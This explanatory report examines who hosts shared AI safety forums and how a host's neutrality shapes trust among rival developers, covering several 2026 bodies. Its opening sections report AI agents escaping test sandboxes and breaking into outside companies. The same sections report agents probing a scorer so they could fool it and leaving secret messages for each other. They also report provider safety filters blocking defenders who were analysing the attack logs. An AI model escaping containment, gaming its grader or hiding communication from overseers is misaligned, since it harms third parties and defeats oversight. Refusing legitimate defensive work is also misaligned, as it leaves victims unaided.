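# Who hosts shared AI safety forums, and how the host's neutrality affects trust

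## What shared AI safety bodies do and what their hosts control

Shared AI safety bodies are forums, databases and testing projects through which organisations that otherwise compete share information about the dangers of AI systems. Most participants are developers, the companies that train AI models; frontier developers train the most capable ones. Governments also take part, as do third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test developers' models or review their safety claims. Each body needs a host to run it day to day and manage its meetings, staff, records and accounts. The host may not be the convener, the party that first brought the participants together. Most of these bodies are young, and several are still only proposals at the end of 2026. Much of the debate about them is about the host, especially when the host is a developer and its competitors would have to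 trust it with information about their mistakes.

### Why rivals need to talk: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet connection, only a proxy for installing software packages. OpenAI (2026) explained in a statement of 21 July and later updates that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy software, Artifactory, moved through the research network to a machine with internet access, and from there reached Hugging Face.

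Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had told the police but did not know which model was behind the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so they used an openly available model on their own machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. According to the chronology in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had no internal alert until 19 July. It found the evidence against its own agents on 20 July and admitted their involvement the next day. For several days, Hugging Face could not identify its attacker, while OpenAI held records that would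 have made this possible but had not understood them.

Other people needed different information about the incident. The maker of Artifactory needed the details of the flaw. The owners of four accounts on outside services, which the agents had accessed with exposed credentials, needed to know about the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed the agents had also hacked one of its customers.

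Rival developers needed to know the more general fact that a supposedly sealed test could leak. OpenAI's public post prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 141,006 evaluation runs, which began on 23 July and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation. The earliest was in April. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. In a later update, Anthropic raised the number of cases to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

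That partner was Irregular, an AI security company that also works with Google, Meta and OpenAI. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Irregular reviewed its own work after the Hugging Face news, and that Google learned in July, through this review, that its Gemini model had entered three outside systems in May. The public heard about the intrusions in September.

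The warning spread by blog post, contractor and newspaper. A shared body probably would not have done better with the April and May cases, because nobody had noticed them. It might have helped in the days after 16 July, when Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions and a handful of developers had logs to compare them with.

Companies have reasons not to contact each other directly. Competitors who exchange information must consider antitrust law, and an admission to a rival may later be used in court or in the rival's sales pitch. The worry about courts is realistic. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

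### Three different jobs

"Sharing safety information" can mean several things, and a host that suits one of them may be wrong for another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, distinguishes two of them in a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief uses "information sharing" only for a continuing exchange in which all participants both give and receive information, and pass on what they know before anything has gone wrong. Developers, researchers, governments and civil society can all take part. In the Forum's own exchange, its six member companies share three kinds of information with each other: weaknesses in models (such as a new way around a safeguard), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and signs that a model has acquired a dangerous ability. Recipients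 may use the information only for safety and security.

The Forum defines incident reporting as a one-way process in which a developer notifies a designated public authority of an event that meets a legal threshold, usually because the law requires it. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, but the statutes define it much more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. California's law SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The European Union's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily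 injury, so a break-in at a software company that hurt nobody does not clearly qualify.

Near misses, events that could have become harmful incidents but did not, are even more likely to be missed. When Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot on 28 October 2026, he said that businesses and governments using AI run into revealing failures that may not trigger any existing duty to report (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). The Frontier Model Forum would have such cases shared voluntarily, arguing that too many minor reports would obscure serious ones. The argument is fair, but it comes from an association whose members would have to file the reports, and which wants those members to have a say in the definitions. In slides for a US government workshop on 14 May 2026, the Forum (2026) stated that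 it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

Incident reports could go to a regulator, a non-regulatory agency or a private exchange. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares the two types of agency, drawing on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The SAFE proposal, described by Cybersecurity Dive, would use a private exchange.

In the third job, shared evaluation, the developer gives outsiders access to the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the test, they receive model versions saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring records, and conversations with the engineers. The evaluators report their findings to OpenAI, and some findings also go to the public. Apollo, for instance, is to examine whether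 models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Strictly, these are agreements between one developer and its testers. Evaluation becomes shared when the same outsider runs comparable tests on several developers' models. Someone then has to decide which tests to run, whose machines to use, and who sees the scores first.

### What a host controls

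Many of a host's powers seem administrative. For example, the host usually has a large say in who may join. A developer running a forum could admit its customers but exclude its closest competitor, whose engineers would then hear about a new attack a week after everyone else.

The host also sets the agenda. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many AI models run on, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 and defined its purpose as building and sharing open tools (*Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*). There is a good case for open tools, but they also benefit a company that can sell hardware to anyone who runs them. A forum built around open tools is an unlikely place to ask whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

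Holding the data may be a host's most sensitive power. Suppose that on 16 July Hugging Face had been able to send its findings to an incident centre hosted by OpenAI. OpenAI would have received the evidence against its own agents four days before it understood what it was looking at and five days before it told anyone. It might have handled the evidence properly, but nobody outside the company could have checked.

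A host can also influence the secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the body and handle its papers. An analyst on the host's payroll who has to write up the host's own accident will be tempted to use milder language, even if no one orders it. A host that keeps the accounts can cut the computing budget of a testing group whose results embarrass it and present the cut as a way to save money.

Finally, a host can control what members publish. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations search software for flaws with an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that members share information and good practice. The original terms kept all findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic relaxed them in May 2026 to let partners tell regulators, other companies or the public what they found, provided they follow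 responsible-disclosure standards. Anthropic says the partners had asked for the secrecy because they feared becoming targets, so the rule did not serve only the host. But Anthropic both issued and changed the rule, and a host with something to hide could have used it to keep a partner quiet. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom* proposes a sensible limit: the organisation involved in an incident may correct errors and point out concrete risks, but should not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe.

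Different kinds of organisation hold these powers today. The Linux Foundation, an open-source foundation, took over NVIDIA's alliance on 2 September 2026, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the press. One entry, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), is an AI-generated summary with a notice that its contents do not represent the organisation's official views.

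| Type of host | Current example | What it runs | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | Anthropic (as of May 2026) | Project Glasswing, a joint search for software flaws | Quartz |
| Industry association | Frontier Model Forum (as of May 2026) | Exchange of threat information among six developers | Frontier Model Forum |
| Open-source foundation | Linux Foundation (since September 2026) | Open Secure AI Alliance, for open security tools | The Stack |
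| Independent non-profit | AI Incident Database (2026) | Public collection of harms and near harms, open to anyone's submissions | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Government | California Office of Emergency Services (2026) | Intake of critical safety incidents under SB 53 | Sidhu and colleagues |
| International organisation | OECD (2026) | AI Incidents Monitor, drawn from press reports | Sidhu and colleagues |

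### Neutrality, reputation and competence

A neutral host has no commercial stake in the findings, and no single participant controls it. An outsider can in principle check this by looking up the host's ownership, income and voting rights. But people can misjudge a host's neutrality in either direction. A testing institute with a university address and one large corporate donor may seem neutral to people who haven't read its accounts, while a scrupulous government agency may never persuade foreign companies that it keeps their secrets from its own country's intelligence services. The Linux Foundation promised the alliance "neutral governance", and the transfer changed who runs it, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members when The Stack reported the move.

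A neutral host can still be careless or lack information, and a self-interested one may have the best engineers in the field. Irregular depended on the developers for its business, but it had no evident reason to favour one of its four clients over another. Its test environment nevertheless had an open internet connection that neither it nor Anthropic knew about. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two and conceded that both could have read the logs more carefully. The OECD also has no model to sell, but its monitor depends on press reports, so it could hardly have listed Google's May break-ins before the press reported them in September.

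Trust is hard to measure, but membership offers some evidence of it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out that NVIDIA's alliance started with more than 35 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, but without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Their absence could reflect distrust of NVIDIA, but it could equally be that these three companies, known for closed models, saw little use in an alliance for open ones.

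Joining a forum takes little effort, however, so what members disclose is more informative than their membership. Anthropic and Google found out in the same month about similar break-ins during tests by the same contractor. Anthropic published an account of each case on 30 July. Google informed the affected companies and federal authorities but did not tell the public until *The Wall Street Journal* had the story. It reasoned that its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped once it identified the targets as real, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the only labs that had not disclosed a lapse. Disclosure within a confidential forum is much harder for outsiders to assess because they cannot see the reports.

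A host's control may also show in whether outsiders accept the findings. When Google assessed itself, Sydney Von Arx, president of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for disclosing late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly. OpenAI gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and they corrected a substantive point in its first account. OpenAI had said in July that its models went to Hugging Face for the test solutions, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Sceptics can use a finding like that. But OpenAI had asked the groups to look only at 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (Forlini, 2026) covers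 a security conference where OpenAI staff revealed that the agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Outsiders still have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the two months before the week the groups reviewed.

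## When one company convenes its rivals

The quickest way to start a safety forum is for one company to invite the others. NVIDIA did this on 27 July 2026, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Its Open Secure AI Alliance began with 37 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, although agents from all three had broken into outside systems during tests. Five weeks later NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. The handover is a rough experiment on whether a new host brings in reluctant rivals.

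### What a company host can take, and what it can offer

Suppose a developer hosts a forum, and a competitor reports that its own agents keep escaping from one kind of test environment. The host's engineers now know a weakness in a rival product. The host can promise to keep the forum's staff apart from its product teams, but the competitor can't check whether it does.

The host also gets to describe the problem. One could treat the Hugging Face breach as a failure to isolate a test, as a flaw in a piece of proxy software, or as proof that safety filters get in the way of defenders. Each reading supports a different remedy, and a company will find it easiest to believe in the remedy it sells. As host, it can fill the forum with members who agree. It also takes the credit for the forum, and if regulators come to see the forum as the host's achievement, a rival that contributes its own embarrassing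 incidents is helping to improve a competitor's reputation.

However, a large company employs people who build agents and know how they fail. It can lend them to the forum, along with the computers they need, without applying for a grant. It can start within days because it has no charter to negotiate. Unlike a neutral host, it may also have had accidents of its own, and by reporting those first it would give the other companies something in return for their reports.

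### The alliance under NVIDIA

NVIDIA is an unusual competitor. It sells chips to most of the companies it might invite, trains its own open models under the name Nemotron, and is an important investor in OpenAI, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*. Fortune (2026) reported that major customers OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are developing their own chips, and that NVIDIA sees open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, as a core source of future revenue.

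The alliance launched during a political argument over open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted that the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict access to Chinese ones. On Friday 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI signed it over the weekend and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The alliance followed on the Monday. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, later said the alliance grew out of the talk of new AI laws in Washington and that NVIDIA wanted to "get ahead of the conversation", according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

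The worry about framing has some basis here. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA presented the breach as a lesson that defenders need open models. That need was real, but NVIDIA did not name OpenAI or discuss why a supposedly sealed test had leaked. It ended by asking policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many of the new AI security initiatives were attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate.

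On 4 August, eight days after the launch, members published the alliance's first substantial document, a draft of SAFE, a proposed confidential exchange of incident reports. The draft was broader than the launch announcement. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* lists some of its remedies, such as blocking an agent's outgoing network traffic by default and checking independently that a test environment is isolated. These measures deal with the leak itself, and a developer of closed models could adopt them without buying anything from NVIDIA.

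NVIDIA used the occasion to show its products. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published the same day, lists its own tools before the other members' contributions. Several of those contributions also depend on NVIDIA's software. Okta and Cisco built theirs around OpenShell, an NVIDIA program that restricts what an agent can see and do, and CrowdStrike was adapting a Nemotron model. OpenShell is open source, but NVIDIA can benefit without charging for it if the industry settles on it.

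There is less evidence that NVIDIA chose members to suit itself. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. Amazon joined that day and Intel is on the expanded list, although both make chips that compete with NVIDIA's. AMD, another rival chipmaker, is not on the list, but the list does not show whether it applied. Some model developers also joined, including the French company Mistral and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Both had open models to promote, since Mistral released a new one on 4 August and SpaceXAI planned to publish Grok's weights.

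As host, NVIDIA brought speed and working code, but the speed came partly from omitting formal governance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, noted that the new body had no charter or board. Members therefore had no written rule to appeal to if NVIDIA changed the agenda.

NVIDIA could not bring first-hand knowledge of the incidents to the forum. Hugging Face was a member and had the victim's records, but OpenAI held the attackers' records, and Anthropic and Google held those of the similar cases. A forum run by one of those three developers would have started with at least one set of logs. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major frontier developers needed to take part, and that the industry also needed agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its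 scope.

### The handover and what it changed

The Linux Foundation, a partner in the Open Secure AI Alliance since its first day, took over the alliance on 2 September. NVIDIA stepped back so that no single vendor would steer the work, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*.

One power, vetting applicants, has clearly moved from NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation. Weatherford said in October that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were waiting. He added that the alliance might not want some companies and organisations as members, but did not say what would disqualify them. A neutral host can also exclude applicants, who would want to know the criteria as much under the Linux Foundation as under NVIDIA.

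The alliance's purpose stayed the same under its new host, the Linux Foundation. Its website still presents open models as the foundation of secure AI and invites members to help shape guidance for regulators. The Linux Foundation had already taken this side. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published on the day of the launch, it reported that it had joined the open-weights letter and urged policymakers to see open models as defensive assets. The foundation sells no chips, so it can be fair between NVIDIA and Intel, but it is not neutral on whether powerful models should be open at all.

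The membership figures are weak evidence that a neutral host attracts more participants. Most of the known growth, from 37 members to more than 120, took place in eight days while NVIDIA hosted the alliance. On 9 October, five weeks after the handover, Tech.eu found more than 100 companies on the alliance's website, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still absent. When asked about OpenAI, Weatherford mentioned the queue but did not say that OpenAI was in it.

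New members did join, including GitLab, which runs a software development platform and announced its membership on 19 October. *Building AI security in the open* (2026) gives GitLab's belief in inspectable tools as the reason and does not mention the change of host. Some of the companies in the queue may have waited for NVIDIA to step aside, but none has said so publicly.

In late September NVIDIA announced a second coalition, the Open Agent Safety Platform, again with more than 100 companies. This one is tied much more closely to NVIDIA's products. The platform combines OpenShell with Sentry, a monitoring system that watches agents continuously and is meant to stop them at once if they misbehave. Financiarul reported that Sentry is proprietary and runs only on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 processors. Monitoring an agent from separate hardware has a sound technical purpose, since the agent should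 find it harder to notice or tamper with the monitor. But anyone who accepts NVIDIA's full answer to rogue agents has to buy NVIDIA's equipment. Arm and Intel supported the platform anyway, because developers can adapt the OpenShell part to other chips.

### NVIDIA and Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face on the same day it handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* takes the date and terms from NVIDIA's filing, which lists a base price of about $11.9 billion plus up to $1 billion in shares to keep the staff. NVIDIA announced the total, $12.93 billion, the next day. Open Source For You's *Nvidia Hands Over the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation* treats Hugging Face as already part of NVIDIA, which is premature because the purchase still needed regulators' approval and NVIDIA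 expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

The purchase matters for the alliance because Hugging Face helped write its main proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names five companies behind the first draft: Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. Once the deal closes, Hugging Face and NVIDIA will have the same owner. The draft recommends that no single vendor control SAFE's findings. This protection will be weaker if the eventual rules count NVIDIA and Hugging Face as two vendors.

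NVIDIA had joined Hugging Face's $235 million funding round in 2023, along with Salesforce, Google, IBM and others. TechRepublic's *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* reports that Hugging Face reportedly refused a further $500 million from NVIDIA in late 2025 because it did not want a dominant investor to influence its decisions. So when the alliance began, NVIDIA was one of several shareholders in Hugging Face, whose misfortune it cited as its reason for acting.

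Open Source For You connects the handover with the purchase and suggests that giving the alliance away helps to preserve an open identity. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove a motive, and the Linux Foundation's early involvement points to a simpler explanation. Still, NVIDIA gave up formal control of the alliance just as it was acquiring Hugging Face, one of the alliance's most persuasive voices because it can speak as the victim. When NVIDIA presented its agent platform in September, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that OpenAI would probably have caught its agents before Hugging Face did if it had used the platform, though he said the claim needed caution and much more transparency. He may well be right, but he had already agreed to sell his company to NVIDIA, and only OpenAI had the records to test the claim.

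### Where the missing developers did join

On 25 June 2026, a month before NVIDIA's launch, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Its founding members included the same rivals (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA), along with banks, telecoms companies and security firms.

AI models can now find software flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can fix them, and several companies may report the same flaw or submit conflicting fixes. Akrites is supposed to put a single response team between the finders and the maintainers. The team works confidentially, passes fixes back to each project, and steps in as maintainer if a critical package has none. Akrites's first funding came from Alpha-Omega, a fund inside the Linux Foundation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had given $12.5 million, managed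 by Alpha-Omega and a sister organization, for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026).

The founding members still advertised a little in the launch announcement, where OpenAI's representative praised its own Patch the Planet programme and NVIDIA's praised open-source AI. But Akrites carries no competitor's name, and its subject suits all of these companies because they all run software they did not write. Members report flaws in other people's code and don't have to admit that their own models escaped, so we can't conclude from Akrites that OpenAI or Google would send the Linux Foundation a confidential account of a failed safety test.

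Another handover, that of the Model Context Protocol, initially looks like a clear success for neutral hosting. Anthropic introduced the protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in late 2024. In December 2025 it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* reports that OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed projects at the same time, and that Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft joined as top-tier members.

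However, OpenAI had adopted the protocol in March 2025, nine months before the transfer, while Anthropic still controlled it. Rivals evidently did not need a neutral host to use a competitor's standard, though they may have wanted one before committing money and their own projects to it. The exchange was also more balanced than NVIDIA's, because several companies gave something up on the same day. A technical standard is easy to share, since a company can use it without revealing anything about its failures.

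| Body | Host at the time | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation, December 2025 | Linux Foundation | Member | Member | Member | PYMNTS |
| Akrites, June 2026 | Linux Foundation | Member | Member | Member | Linux Foundation |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, July 2026 | NVIDIA | Absent | Absent | Absent | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, October 2026 | Linux Foundation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tech.eu |
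| Open Agent Safety Platform, September 2026 | NVIDIA | Did not sign, but works on OpenShell | Did not sign | Supports it | Financiarul |

The developers missing from the alliance still did not join after the Linux Foundation took it over, and Anthropic supported a coalition that NVIDIA runs itself. These last two rows count against the conclusion that frontier developers trust the Linux Foundation and distrust NVIDIA.

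The Stack reported that when the alliance launched, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had stayed out because people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. This position also suits Anthropic's business, since it sells closed models. Whatever its motive, Anthropic objected to the alliance's subject, and a different host could not have removed that objection.

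The absence of OpenAI, Google and Meta is harder to explain. All three have released open-weight models and signed the letter supporting them, so the dispute over openness does not explain it. Rivalry over chips is also a weak explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon are designing chips too and both joined. The three companies may distrust NVIDIA, see no benefit in membership, or need more than five weeks for legal review. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the Defense Factory as an automated operation that the company is building to find and fix vulnerabilities, although Financiarul suggests it is OpenAI's own security consortium.

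Companies can also cooperate without appearing on a membership list. OpenAI never signed up to the platform, but it told the news site TechCrunch that it supported NVIDIA's work on agent security, and it helps develop OpenShell. Measuring the effect of the host alone would require comparing two forums with the same subject and obligations, and knowing which companies each had invited. The closest comparison is the alliance before and after 2 September, but the alliance had little hope of winning over Anthropic under any host and had not yet asked anyone for an incident report.

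### Why rivals sometimes accept a competitor as host

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's joint search for software flaws, has attracted competitors without a neutral host. When Anthropic launched it in April 2026, the first partners included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities and that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. Companies that wanted to search their own software with it had to accept Anthropic's terms.

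The host's expertise and money took the place of neutrality. Partners therefore depended on the host, which set the programme's secrecy rule and later relaxed it. A partner that disagreed could argue or leave, but leaving risked losing access to the model. This kind of host works well while it has something nobody else can supply. Its position would weaken if a competitor released an equally good model.

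Rivals follow a competitor even more readily when they only have to sign a letter. More than 150 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, according to TechInformed. The letter calls for more defenders to have access to AI models with cyber skills. OpenAI itself distributes such models through a network of partners, which it says has announced more than 35 products and services. Signing the letter doesn't reveal a company's weaknesses, so rivals could endorse OpenAI's message without having to trust OpenAI with anything.

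### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI is the best-known example of a supplier that served rival developers and then lost its neutrality. It sold them training data that people had written or labelled by hand. To order this data, a developer may have to show the supplier an unreleased product or explain which skills its next model should have, so Scale knew a good deal about several competitors' plans.

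In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49 per cent stake in Scale AI and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days Google, Scale's largest customer, was preparing to leave, according to Reuters (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025). Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back. Reuters reported that Meta's competitors feared that continuing to work with Scale would expose their research priorities to a rival. Scale said that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data.

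OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but it had begun reducing that work months before the deal, so it is a poor example of the effect. Some of the other customers may also have had doubts about quality or price. Even so, this is better evidence than the membership lists. The investment changed who owned nearly half of Scale and where its founder worked, but the service was the same the week after as the week before. Nobody had shown that Meta had seen any customer's data, but the possibility was enough to drive customers away, and Meta's lack of voting rights did not reassure Google.

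Google could take its orders to other labelling companies, but a developer that leaves the only incident exchange has nowhere else to learn about its rivals' failures. Some members might therefore stay in a forum they no longer trust and report less, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a cancelled contract.

Hugging Face may soon provide a second test. More than 200,000 companies use its platform to find, evaluate and run models, and some of them compete with NVIDIA. NVIDIA has promised to keep the platform open and to keep supporting other manufacturers' chips. Scale gave Meta's competitors a similar assurance, but Google still started looking to leave.

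## Bodies run jointly by competing developers

Competing developers can also host a forum jointly. They set up an association and each takes a seat on its board, so no single company controls the reports or gets the credit for the forum. That removes the worry that drove Google away from Scale AI. But the members also share interests that outsiders do not. Every developer would like its embarrassing accidents to stay private and safety rules to stay cheap to follow. A jointly run body is therefore not a neutral host, even if no single participant controls it, because its members have a commercial stake in the findings.

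American developers have one working body of this kind, the Frontier Model Forum, and a plan for another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Forum shares information among its members, while the Authority would write rules for them, which would require much more trust from everyone else.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and these six were still the only members in June 2026. NVIDIA, xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The members fund the Forum and their representatives sit on its board, while an executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it day to day.

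On 4 June 2026 Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, described the Forum to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives as an industry-supported non-profit. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole promised not to advocate specific measures. But he later advised policymakers to strengthen the existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, "rather than creating entirely new channels". His reason, that people who already trust each other can act faster than a new institution, is sensible, but he was also advising Congress on whether to create a competitor to his own organisation.

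### The March 2025 agreement

The founders asked the Forum to build trusted ways to share safety information among companies, governments and others. The companies did not agree on how to share it among themselves until 28 March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It also practised sharing information that members were already making public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies.

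The agreement covers the Forum's three categories: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and tampered training data. A member reporting a threat may tell the other members who is attacking and how. Capabilities of concern include helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer networks, and acting autonomously.

A company loses little by reporting a vulnerability or a threat, since the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models and a spy who tries to steal one model will probably try the others. If members withhold anything, it is most likely to be information about their models' capabilities. A developer that warns its rivals that its unreleased model can break into corporate networks also reveals how good its next product will be.

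The published categories do not mention incidents, so it isn't clear where an accident like the Hugging Face breach belongs. The threat category covers attacks on models, not by them, but OpenAI could have reported the breach as a flaw or a worrying capability. Hugging Face could not have received such a report, because the agreement restricted the information to member firms.

### What the members have shared

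In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had successfully shared information under the agreement. Its *Progress Update* gives security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could come from an attacker or from a biologist or security engineer with a legitimate purpose. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

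The update contains no count of reports and no example of a member fixing a problem because a rival had warned it. When Meserole testified four months later, he referred the subcommittee to the same update for details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or two of them supply nearly everything. They also can't tell whether members receive warnings before the problems become public, or whether any member has ever reported a dangerous capability before releasing the model that has it.

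Some of this secrecy is necessary because publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many reports each member filed in each category, and how long members typically waited before filing, without revealing any jailbreaks.

The break-ins of 2026 are an indirect test of whether the Forum's members warn each other privately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all members, and all four have had models reach beyond their test environments. Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's public post of 21 July, so the search seems to have been prompted by that post rather than by a private warning through the Forum. This is only weak evidence against the Forum, because OpenAI had learned it was responsible just one day earlier and had little time to warn anyone privately.

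Google's case is harder to excuse and harder to judge. Google learned in July that Gemini had entered three outside systems, and the public learned of this in September. Nobody outside the six companies can find out whether Google told the other five members everything in the meantime, in which case the Forum did its job well, or told them nothing.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

The Forum can recommend good practice, but its published agreement gives it no power to make a member test a model or report an accident. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body, a new American organisation that would examine the strongest models before developers released them. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports his view that industry should supply most of the money, so that the body could attract "world-class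 technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. An industry funds and largely runs a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its own members.

Hassabis had asked for government backing. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he thought the body could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. The White House considered something similar and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in the Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,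 blames public opposition from Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and to coordinate on testing and auditing. The next day, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussing a standards body before the essay was published. OpenAI confirmed the discussions on 15 September.

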